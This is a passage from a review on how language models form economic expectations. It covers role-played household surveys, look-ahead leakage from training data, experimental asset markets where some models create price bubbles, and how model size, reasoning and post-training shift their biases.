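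A panel like this is close to one forecaster answering 2,368 times, even though it looks like a group of forecasters. Researchers should therefore compare its error-revision coefficient with those of individual human forecasters.

### Simulated households

Researchers who simulate household surveys openly instruct the model to role-play, so its answers are harder to confuse with its own forecasts. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) of the Bank of England gave GPT-3.5 instructions that begin "You are pretending to be the person described". They described the age, income, housing and social class of real respondents to the bank's survey, and asked the model how much prices had risen and would rise. They also gave it recent inflation rates, which for the February 2023 survey were 17 percent for food, 9.8 percent for restaurants, 88 percent for energy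 and 5 percent for everything else.

Anesti and colleagues estimated how much each piece of information contributed to GPT-3.5's answers using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one piece to every combination of the others. GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to food prices, as people are. Food made up about 10 percent of the price index, so a ten-point rise in food inflation should have raised estimates of overall inflation by about one point. Its answers matched people's much better for averages and broad social groups than for individuals. They conclude that GPT-3.5 lacked a consistent model of how inflation works.

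GPT-3.5's sensitivity to food prices could be a bias in the model or a correct prediction about British shoppers. Repeating the prompt without the role-play and asking for the official inflation rate would help show which. If the model still gave food too much weight, the bias would be in the model.

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast American inflation in 2021 in the role of an experienced economist, a young one or one of unspecified age, using data available at four different dates. The experienced economist initially forecast higher inflation than the young one, and the gap narrowed as data accumulated. Real households showed a similar split in February 2021, when the median forecast was 4 percent among people over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, and 3 percent among people under 40. Because the same model with the same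 data gave different forecasts in different roles, a forecast made in one of these roles can't be taken as the model's own.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can predict households' survey answers. It combines six American surveys into 32 tasks, one of which is to predict a household's expected inflation after an inflation surprise. It gives 13 models each household's characteristics, its previous answers and the state of the economy, and compares their predictions with a no-change forecast. On numerical tasks involving a policy change or another shock, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an error 13.6 percent smaller than that of the no-change forecast. These tasks also cover spending after tax rebates and earnings after job loss, among other things, so the average is weak evidence of how well the model predicts inflation expectations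 in particular.

The results on revisions are clearer for tasks in which households gave probabilities, for example for different rates of inflation, and no model beat the no-change forecast on these. In the tasks without a policy change or other shock, 27 percent of households' answers were identical to their previous ones, and the models predicted too much change. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the no-change forecast for households that changed their answers, but this gain was smaller than their loss on households that did not.

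This resembles overreaction, but the mistake is in predicting how much other people revise their beliefs. A model could overestimate those revisions and still revise its own forecasts correctly. The benchmark also rewards a model for predicting human errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B on household answers and averaged 16 predictions for each question, which cut its numerical error by 24 percent. This made it better at predicting what households would answer, whether or not their beliefs were rational.

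### Look-ahead leakage

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a model uses outcomes it saw in training to "forecast" the past. It usually makes a model look more accurate and therefore less biased. *The Ghost in the Machine*, a later version of Bybee's (2023) headline study, makes this point and argues that leakage would make human-like errors harder to find.

The argument is sound for stock returns, because a model that had memorized crashes would not make its most optimistic forecasts before low returns. But leakage could create the result for economic news. If GPT-3.5 had memorized that inflation rose more than expected, it would answer "increase" when the professionals' forecasts were too low, which would produce the positive correlation with their errors. Bybee has some evidence against this. In a regression that included both the professionals' revisions and the actual outcomes, GPT-3.5's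 answers were clearly related to the revisions (coefficient 0.25) but hardly to the outcomes (0.02).

A model may also have memorized people's predictions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that human forecasts in the training data can make a comparison with people circular. Surveys of investors and professionals are public and reported in the press, so a model could reproduce their ups and downs from memory. This leakage would make the model's expectations look more like people's rather than more rational.

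Telling a model to ignore later events is not enough, because earlier research reviewed in *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found that models still recall past economic figures when told to respect a cutoff date. Hansen and colleagues included such an instruction, so they also asked GPT-4o mini to recall the actual values. They report that its recall errors were on average 16 times as large as its forecast errors for the current quarter. This rules out exact recall of most figures, but a model could still benefit from knowing that a deep recession followed the summer of 2008.

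Arunkumar and colleagues tested for this vaguer kind of memory. They gave models only a date and asked whether American GDP had grown at an annual rate above or below 2 percent in that quarter. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. But models trained only on text from before the quarters in question scored as high as 0.64 because they had general expectations about different periods, so a score of 0.6 does not prove memory. Six of seven modern models still scored significantly higher than the main comparison model, which had no access to later text.

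It is less clear how much this memory improves forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues used the models to read central bank statements and forecast current GDP growth. Leakage appeared to change the forecast errors by a few percent, but they had only enough data to reliably detect changes of about 9 percent or more.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to remove names and dates from the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with stock returns. This is difficult with news. Anyone who knows American politics can date the headline "Bush Offers Tax Cuts and Tight Budgets to Aid 'Faltering' Economy" to within a few years. Removing the names would also remove information that a forecaster at the time had.

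Another safeguard is to test only on events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoffs are not guarantees, because later material can enter during post-training. They recommend using the model's release date instead. This stricter standard excludes much of the evidence. Bybee's later headlines run from September 2021 to March 2023, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Iadisernia and Camassa used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so only two of their six later surveys came after its release.

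The most thorough way to keep knowledge of later events out of a model's forecasts is to train it only on text from before a given date. Arunkumar and colleagues describe two families of models trained this way. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has twelve versions with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A researcher could give each year's headlines to the version that ends the year before. But these models have at most about 1.6 billion parameters, so their mistakes may come from weak reading or arithmetic and not reflect how larger models behave.

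Chaudhry proposes a compromise for larger models, in which a small model trained only on earlier text would turn each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researcher would then use these numbers to predict ChatGPT's answers and keep only the predictable part. This should remove much of what ChatGPT knows about later events, although the prediction formula could still pick up some of it.

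Comparing language models with different training cutoffs could also show whether the period a model learns from shapes its forecasts, as it does for simple statistical models. Stevanović found that a statistical model fitted to all the available data predicted inflation of about 3.5 percent for 2021, but came much closer to the actual 6.9 percent when fitted only to data from 1973 to 1980. The experiment with Claude and ChatGPT changed only the role in the prompt, so it does not show whether the same is true of language models.

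The next table shows which survey results have been tested on data from after the models' stated cutoffs.

| Result | Later data | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers to headlines match surveys (Bybee) | September 2021 to March 2023 | Yes, with correlations of 0.46 for individual investors and 0.61 for professionals' revisions |
| GPT-3.5 is optimistic after high returns and before low ones (Bybee) | None | Untested |
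| Simulated professionals are more accurate than real ones (Hansen and colleagues) | Four quarters of 2024 | Mixed, with the human median often more accurate |
| GPT-4o is about as accurate as European professionals (Iadisernia and Camassa) | Six surveys in 2024 and 2025 | Broadly |
| GPT-3.5 is especially sensitive to food prices (Anesti and colleagues) | The whole study | Yes |
| Most models predict households' numerical answers better than a no-change forecast (Huang and colleagues) | Data released after 16 February 2026 | Yes, with similar performance |

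The result most relevant to inherited extrapolation is how optimism relates to returns over the following year. It remains untested because Bybee's later sample covers only 19 months, which is too short to establish the relationship. A much longer test is now possible, using several years of headlines from after the model's release and a question that specifies future returns.

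## Simulated markets in which forecasts move prices

Forecasts affect prices in real markets because investors who expect a price to rise buy, and their buying pushes the price up. The experiments described so far did not include this effect. When it is present, extrapolative forecasts can partly come true, which makes it harder to tell when extrapolation is an error. Economists study this in a laboratory market where the price depends on the participants' own forecasts, and several groups have now replaced the participants with language models.

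### A price made of forecasts

The standard design comes from *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008). Six people each advise a pension fund, and their only task is to forecast the price of a share for 50 periods. They know that cash earns 5 percent per period and that the share pays an average dividend of 3. They see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other people's forecasts or the formula for the price:

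price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, and the forecast comes true. 60 is the share's fundamental value, which is the value of a dividend of 3 in every future period at an interest rate of 5 percent (3/0.05). If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103/1.05 = 98.1. The price is closer to 60 than the forecast was, but only by about a twentieth of the gap, so almost any shared forecast nearly comes true.

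People have to forecast the next price before they know the current one, so they can use only prices up to the previous period. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by 7 or more earns nothing.

A bubble forms if people follow the trend strongly enough. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 65, and everyone forecasts 65 plus some multiple of that rise. If the multiple is 0.4, they forecast 67, and the price goes to 66.7 and then 67.0 before it turns back towards 60. If the multiple is 1.3, they forecast 71.5, and the price goes to 71.0 and then 77.8, with each rise larger than the last. The threshold for a bubble is a multiple slightly above 1.

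*Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) reports that bubbles formed in five of the six human groups, with prices up to fifteen times the fundamental value. Prices crashed only after forecasts reached a limit of 1,000, which participants learned of only when they tried to exceed it. Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32 people and saw large bubbles in six of seven markets, so a few eccentric forecasters in small groups cannot explain the bubbles.

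### Fifteen models in the same market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models nearly the same instructions as the human participants. They first ran markets with six copies of one model and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

Five models formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini did so in every market, and Qwen3-32B, which also extrapolated monthly share returns strongly, did so in 6 of 15. Seven other models formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasters failed a test for bias. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or near 60. Written reasoning mattered, since Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles with its reasoning switched off, and neither did OLMO-Think's non-reasoning counterpart.

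The next table compares people with three of the models. It converts the published percentages of overpricing into prices.

| | People | Qwen3-14B | o3-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a bubble | 5 of 6 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average price | 204 | 255 | 430 | 60 |
| Average peak price | 790 | 919 | 913 | 60 |
| Periods from start of bubble to peak | 15.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | – |
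| Periods from peak to half the peak price | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.7 | – |
| Forecasters who failed the bias test | 69% | 75% | 83% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B's bubbles were similar to people's in frequency and height, but they grew more than twice as fast and took longer to deflate.

In theory, perfectly rational forecasters could also sustain a bubble in this market if the gap between the price and 60 grew by exactly 5 percent per period, because the rising price would then make up for the low dividend. Saxena and colleagues found that the gap grew significantly faster than that in 80 percent of the human bubbles and 95 percent of Qwen3-14B's, which rules out this explanation for most of them. The gap grew significantly faster in only one in six of o3's bubbles.

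For the seven models in the middle group, failing the bias test is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The test regresses the actual price on each forecaster's forecasts, and the forecaster fails if the slope differs significantly from 1 or the constant from 0. But random errors in the forecasts also lower the slope. If the price stays close to 60 and a forecaster forecasts 60 plus a random error each time, high forecasts don't coincide with high prices, and the slope is close to 0. GPT-4.1's markets had an average price of 60, yet 81 percent of its forecasters failed. In all seven models' markets, most of the squared error came from disagreement between copies of the same model, which is what random errors would produce, although the copies also shared some error.

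The bubbles are better evidence of trend-following, because in markets where they formed, the models' written justifications often projected accelerating growth and seldom mentioned a fundamental value.

### When following the trend pays

These forecasters earn points for being close to the actual price, whatever the share is worth. In the example above, the price has risen from 60 to 65. Suppose five forecasters use a multiple of 1.3 and the sixth always forecasts 60. The five forecast 71.5 for the next period, and the current price is 69.1. They then forecast 74.5 for the period after, which makes the next price 71.5, exactly as they had forecast. The sixth forecaster, who knows the fundamental value, is wrong by 11.5 and earns nothing.

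The rational forecast in this market therefore depends on what the other forecasters do. A forecaster surrounded by trend-followers should follow the trend too, so a bubble does not by itself prove that anyone's beliefs were biased. Forecast errors can also be misleading. If the sixth forecaster also used a multiple of 1.3, the next price would be 77.8 and all six forecasts would be 6.3 too low, so the forecasters would seem to underreact while the bubble grew.

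Saxena and colleagues tested how models respond to trend-followers by putting one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models started by forecasting 60, as they did in markets with only copies of themselves, and switched to following the trend when this failed. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to justify its forecasts by what it expected the other participants to forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies in its markets. GPT-5 Mini mixed the trend with the fundamental value for longer and earned 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen copies in its markets.

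Gemini 3 Flash's success came with faster bubbles, which took 6.1 periods to form and 5.9 to fall by half, compared with 9.2 for each when GPT-5 Mini was the sixth forecaster. Switching to the trend was the right response, although both models' forecasts were still far from the best possible, with scores well below the maximum of 1,300 points.

Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash all start at 60, so the price in their market never moves and they never see a trend. This calm market shows that the model can work out the fundamental value and expects its copies to do the same, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a rising price. In a separate test, Saxena and colleagues showed every model the same gently accelerating series of prices and asked for a forecast. The most capable models generally stayed near 60 in their own markets, regardless of how steeply their forecasts continued this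 series.

Markets that mixed six models were unpredictable. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles in single-model markets, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs. In 12 percent of the mixed runs, the price stayed fairly calm for the first 25 periods before a bubble formed. Prices rose above 655, roughly the highest level possible if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have raised its forecasts.

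Researchers could separate bias from a sensible response to other forecasters by placing one model alongside five simple programs that always forecast 60. If the model forecast 72, the average forecast would be 62 and the price 61.9. The best forecast would always be close to 60, so a model that still extrapolated small price rises would be making a mistake.

### Why earlier markets were calmer

Older models had seemed more rational than people in a different kind of market. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of a model trade shares with one another for 30 periods. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earned 5 percent, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so the fundamental value was always 14. In 19 human markets with the same rules, the average price was typically about 21 away from this value.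 The typical gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models.

Two features of the trading market make it easier for a model to stay rational. The prompt gives the final price of 14, whereas a participant in the forecasting market has to calculate 60 and is never sure of receiving it. Traders can also profit from knowing the value, by selling a share for 20 when it will end up worth 14. In the forecasting market, someone who knows the value earns nothing from it unless the others agree. But people had the same advantages in the trading market and still produced large bubbles, so these features don't explain the difference between people and these models in this setting.

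This result may not hold under small changes to the setting. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a similar market for 20 periods with 14 models. Their prompt stated that the share was always worth exactly 14, yet the typical gap was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, about six times as large as in the earlier study. Averaged over all the models, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as in a human bubble.

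Ouyang and Sui also asked the traders for price forecasts. When the price had risen by 10 percent in the latest period, the traders expected a return over the next ten periods that was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Ouyang and Sui call this extrapolation and attribute it to training on human text, but they do not compare it with how actual returns responded to past returns, so it is unclear how much of the extrapolation was unwarranted. In their markets, an excess of buy orders predicted a further rise in the next period, so some short-run momentum could have been real. Expecting the rise to last ten periods is harder to defend, because prices tended to come back down.

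Some of these traders seem to have known that the share was overpriced. Ouyang and Sui had another model, DeepSeek, score features of the traders' written plans. One of the features that increased most during bubbles was a strategy of buying an overpriced share to resell it. A trader who pays 20 for a share and correctly expects to sell it for 22 has no biased belief about its price.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a forecasting market similar to the one in *Machine Spirits*, except that participants forecast only one period ahead. They estimated how much each copy's forecast responded to the latest price change. Among people, this trend coefficient averaged 0.67, so a price rise of 3 added about 2 to the forecast. GPT-4's coefficients were close to this and GPT-3.5's were higher. With enough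 memory of its earlier answers, GPT-4 soon settled at a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings.

The shorter horizon helps explain why these markets did not explode. Suppose a forecaster expects each price change to be 0.67 times the previous one. To forecast one period ahead, the forecaster adds 0.67 times the latest change to the latest price, and the market settles down. To forecast two periods ahead, the forecaster adds 0.67 + 0.67², or 1.12 times the change, which is just enough to make the price swings grow and can produce bubbles.

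Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also ran markets in which higher forecasts lowered the price, as happens when farmers expect a high price and plant too much. In these markets, the trend coefficient was about zero for both people and models. This is evidence against a fixed habit of extrapolating, unlike the result for simulated stock returns, where GPT-4o responded almost equally to the latest return at every level of persistence. But prices in these markets overshoot in alternate directions instead of forming trends. The prompts also described how each market worked, so the models did not have to infer the difference from prices alone.

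Copies of one model differed less from one another than people did. People in the rising-price markets fell into two groups, one starting from the last price and the other blending it with their own previous forecast. The models did not split this way. A market of near-identical forecasters is likely to end the same way each time. In *Machine Spirits*, 14 of the 15 models either always or never formed bubbles on their own, while Qwen3-32B formed them only some of the time.

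A small, accidental change in one forecast can still change the direction of such a market. One of GPT-3.5's bubbles stopped growing when a single copy of the model cut its forecast by 2.5, although it had just written that it expected the price to rise further. The written reasons in these experiments therefore do not always match the forecasts.

### Recognising the exercise

The forecasting market has been in the economics literature since 2008, and its fundamental value can be calculated with a textbook formula. Saxena and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models had memorized the experiment. They searched the models' justifications for telltale words such as "Hommes", and they showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what it had found and how high the bubbles went.

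Four models, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the original paper. They and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stated its main finding, though not every time. None mentioned that prices had come close to 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. The smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, showed no sign of recognising the paper or its results.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory did not drive the main results. This is convincing for Qwen3-14B's bubbles, but all three models that stayed at or near 60 showed some knowledge of the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. o3 also showed knowledge of the paper but formed a bubble every time, so recognition does not determine how a model behaves. Still, a model that recognises the exercise may forecast 60 because that is the expected answer. Changing the dividend would not prevent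 this, because the model could redo the division. Starting the market partway through a price rise would be a harder test, because the fundamental value would no longer be enough to forecast the next price.

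## Differences by model size, generation and post-training

Some language models forecast artificial series almost correctly or kept prices in a simulated market at fundamental value, while others overreacted to noise or pushed prices to fifteen times that value. A pattern in these differences could help explain where the bias comes from. If the bias shrinks as models become more capable, that would suggest that weaker models lack the skill to forecast well. A bias that is absent from base models and appears in post-training would point to the examples or human ratings that developers use at that stage.

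### Sixteen psychology questions

In their chart experiment, Bini and colleagues found less overreaction in large models than in small ones. They also asked twelve models sixteen classic psychology questions. They took three models from each of four companies: a large one, a smaller one of the same generation and a large one of the previous generation. For Google, these were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model answered every question 100 times, and Bini and colleagues sorted the answers into rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) and other.

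Ten of the questions are about beliefs and have a correct answer, such as the chance of tails after a coin has landed on heads. The other six are about preferences, such as whether to accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. For these, "rational" means consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice.

Newer and larger models answered the belief questions much more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Meta's Llama 3 70B to five. On the six preference questions, however, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

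The next table gives the average differences across the four companies, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Rational answers, beliefs | Human-like answers, beliefs | Rational answers, preferences | Human-like answers, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer generation against older | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Larger model against smaller | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 (not significant) |

These estimates are less certain than the thousands of answers behind them suggest, because the large models nearly always gave the same kind of answer each time they were asked a question. In 35 of the 40 combinations of a large model and a belief question, the share of rational answers was exactly 0 or 100 percent. The repetitions therefore add little information, and the comparison effectively depends on ten questions and four models in each group. Bini and colleagues account for the small number of questions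 in their margins of error, but not for the small number of models.

They class only four of the belief questions as tests of extrapolation. In one, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and the model has to say which has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The small one does, because percentages vary more in small samples. Someone who overlooks this may also read too much into a few good months on the stock market. Two more questions test the same principle, one with the average height of men registering at two post offices and the other with beads drawn from two urns. The fourth describes a man and asks how likely he is to be an engineer, given the numbers of engineers and lawyers in his group.

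| Percentage of rational answers | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Post offices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Urns | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Engineers and lawyers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each failed one question, a different one for each model. A model that generally ignored sample size would fail all three questions about it, so these failures look like difficulties with particular problems.

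The questions also never required a model to predict the next value in a series. A model can correctly state that small samples are unreliable without applying this in a forecast, just as GPT-4o could name extrapolation as a common investor error and still extrapolate. The engineer question made the base rate hard to miss by including versions with 70 and 30 engineers in the same prompt. The total out of ten also includes the gambler's fallacy, although a model that stops expecting reversals is no less likely to extrapolate.

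### Memory, size and other explanations

Bini and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for these trends but tested neither. Larger models may have more rational beliefs because more training data and computing power help them identify statistical truths. Their preferences may become more human-like because developers rely more on human ratings when training them. The second explanation is especially hard to check with these models, since developers trained all twelve on human ratings and do not disclose how much of this training each received.

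Memorization could explain both trends. Most of the questions are decades old, and Bini and colleagues' prompts stay close to the original wording, even keeping the name of Linda the bank teller. Textbooks give the correct answers to the belief questions and explain the mistake, but for the preference questions they report what most people choose. A larger model that remembers more of this literature could therefore give correct answers to belief questions and popular answers to preference questions.

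GPT-3's trouble with slightly altered versions of famous problems supports this explanation, but other evidence in Tang and Kejriwal's review counts against it. In a test of 18 biases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved similarly on well-known problems and on new versions, set in a business, that they could not have seen. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but also more biased in several contexts. In another test, GPT-4 avoided the intuitive errors that older models made on altered versions of the Linda problem and similar puzzles. So some of the improvement across generations is probably real.

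The effect of size is harder to establish because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their models. Bini and colleagues rely on unofficial estimates, such as 1 trillion parameters for Claude 3 Opus and 20 billion for Claude 3 Haiku. They classify GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 without an estimate of its size. GPT-4o is also a year newer and scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5), so it is hard to attribute its overreaction on artificial series to a general lack of ability.

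Meta publishes its models' sizes. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B have similar designs and training data, so they make the cleanest comparison of size in the study. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained the newer model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. None of the Llama models could read charts, so the forecasting experiment did not include the models best suited to isolating the effect of size.

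### Capable models that still extrapolate

In Chen and colleagues' forecasts of stock market returns, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model in the same line as Gemini 1.5 Pro, extrapolated even more strongly than GPT-4o. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability removes the bias.

One possible reason for the difference is that a psychology question looks like an exercise with a right answer. The models in Li and Rui's experiments were much more likely to apply Bayes' rule when the prompt asked them to "compute" a probability. A request for a forecast from a list of returns contains no such cue. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same model to "compute" the expected return from the same figures.

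An investment experiment by Bini and colleagues also suggests that larger models may respond more to past returns in some settings. They showed the six models that could read charts a year of prices for each of 1,000 American stocks, and asked four times per stock how much of 1,000 monetary units the model would invest. They then related the amounts to an average of each stock's past daily returns, weighted toward the parts of the chart that attract the eye. With other features of the returns held constant, the relationship was more positive for the larger Claude and Gemini models than for the smaller versions. For GPT, the difference was not significant.

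Bini and colleagues interpret the result as a human-like preference, but it could also reflect a belief, since a model that expected eye-catching gains to continue would also invest more. The result is also weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than the comparison between sizes suggests. The smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less when the average was high, while the larger ones mostly did not. Only Claude 3 Opus invested noticeably more when the average was high.

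In simulated markets, bubbles came from models of middling capability that also projected steep price rises. Saxena and colleagues ranked their fifteen models by average score on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), AIME 25 (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). Less capable models seldom projected accelerating growth consistently enough to sustain a bubble, while the most capable ones generally worked out the fundamental value of 60 and stayed there.

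Among Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B never formed bubbles, Qwen3-14B always did, and Qwen3-32B sometimes did. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o Mini never formed them, o3-mini and o3 always did, and the newer GPT-5 Mini never did. Comparing only two models from either series could therefore suggest that greater capability increases or reduces trend-chasing, depending on which two are chosen.

### Written reasoning

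Post-training also differs between models, and in recent years one of its main aims has been to make them reason in writing before they answer. The same markets allow two comparisons of models with and without long reasoning. The research institute Ai2 built OLMO3-7B-Think and OLMO3-7B-Instruct from the same base model, but trained the first to reason at length and the second to answer directly. Qwen3-14B has a switch that turns long reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. The table below also includes two DeepSeek reasoning models of similar size.

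| Model | Long reasoning | Markets with a bubble | Forecasters who failed the bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B-Think | Yes | 17 of 17 | 95% |
| OLMO3-7B-Instruct | No | 0 of 20 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 20 of 20 | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 0 of 40 | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 0 of 17 | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 0 of 19 | 87% |

The average price was about 425 in OLMO3-7B-Think's markets and 68 in OLMO3-7B-Instruct's. Since the two models share a base model, their different post-training must explain the gap. Ai2 also trained them on different examples and tasks, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Qwen3-14B offers a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. None of its 40 markets had a bubble with long reasoning off, and all 20 did with it on. Even with it off, the prompt required a brief justification before each forecast, so the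 comparison is between long and short reasoning.

Long reasoning probably has this effect because it helps a mid-sized model fit a curve. Suppose the price has gone from 60 to 62 to 66. A forecaster who adds the latest change twice expects 74 two periods later. One who notices that the changes are doubling expects 90, and if the others do the same, the price rises rapidly. When Saxena and colleagues left long reasoning off and told Qwen3-14B to look for quadratic, exponential and other accelerating trends, it formed bubbles in 52 percent of 40 markets. That supports the explanation, although the prompt also told the model to take its time and think step by step, which could have affected the result.

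Reasoning does not make every model follow trends. The two DeepSeek models formed no bubbles, and in the stock market forecasts o1-preview extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. Reasoning seems to help a model carry out whatever method it uses, and Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think used the method of continuing the trend.

It is less clear that reasoning made their beliefs more biased, because following a trend works in this market when the other forecasters do the same. The last column of the table doesn't resolve this, since random errors also make forecasters fail the bias test when prices are calm. An artificial series would be a better test because forecasts cannot affect its later values. The experiment would be easy to run, since Qwen3-32B, which Gao and colleagues used for their series, has the same reasoning switch.

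### Tests that separate pretraining from post-training

Neither the OLMO pair nor the Qwen switch shows whether post-training created the tendency to follow trends. The base model might already have had it, in which case OLMO3-7B-Instruct's training suppressed it. Only comparing a base model with its own tuned versions can isolate the effect of post-training, because models from different companies also differ in pretraining text, size and design.

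The models in the chart and stock experiments and the fifteen in the simulated markets were all post-trained assistants. Gao and colleagues use "base model" to mean Qwen3-32B before their own fine-tuning, but Alibaba had already post-trained it as an assistant.

Base models are hard to test because they may respond to a question with more questions. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by comparing the probabilities base models assigned to each possible answer. They tested three model families before and after tuning. None of their tasks involved forecasting, but the results are among the most direct evidence on how post-training affects other human biases in language models.

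One of these was the certainty effect, an excessive attraction to sure things. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. A consistent person should still prefer the $3,000, but many people switch to the $4,000. Another was belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion.

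Itzhak and colleagues compared each model's choices on prompts designed to trigger a bias with its choices on similar, neutral prompts. A model that chose the target answer on 90 percent of the bias prompts and 70 percent of the neutral ones would have a bias score of 0.20. The next table shows the scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias on invalid arguments.

| Model family and bias | Base model | Tuned on instructions | Also tuned on human ratings |
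|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3, belief bias | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| T5, certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |
| T5, belief bias | 0.03 | 0.39 | – |
| Mistral 7B, certainty effect | 0.03 | 0.29 | – |
| Mistral 7B, belief bias | 0.05 | 0.31 | – |

Every score in the table rose after tuning, although the change in T5's certainty effect was not significant. In the GPT-3 family, belief bias rose mostly with instruction tuning, while the certainty effect rose most in the version that also had training on human ratings. The certainty effect concerns preferences, so this fits Bini and colleagues' conjecture that ratings make preferences more human-like. It is only one family, however, and OpenAI has not disclosed everything else that changed between versions. Results for the third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. (This is the tendency to switch towards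 an option when a clearly worse version of it is added.)

A low score in a base model may also mean that the model failed to follow the task. In the decoy questions, the GPT-3 base model chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. A model that answers this way cannot show a human bias, and training it to follow the question could make it look more biased. Itzhak and colleagues checked this by adding examples that showed the question format but not the bias. The Mistral base model's certainty effect then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. This suggests that the base model already had the bias and needed only a clearer prompt to show it. The other base models' scores stayed low, though, so failure to follow the format does not explain all the results.

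The effect of size was inconsistent here too. When Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, the larger one scored higher on three of the five measures and lower on the other two.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on the data used to tune it. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original tuned versions had different biases, and tuned each on the instruction data from both versions. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

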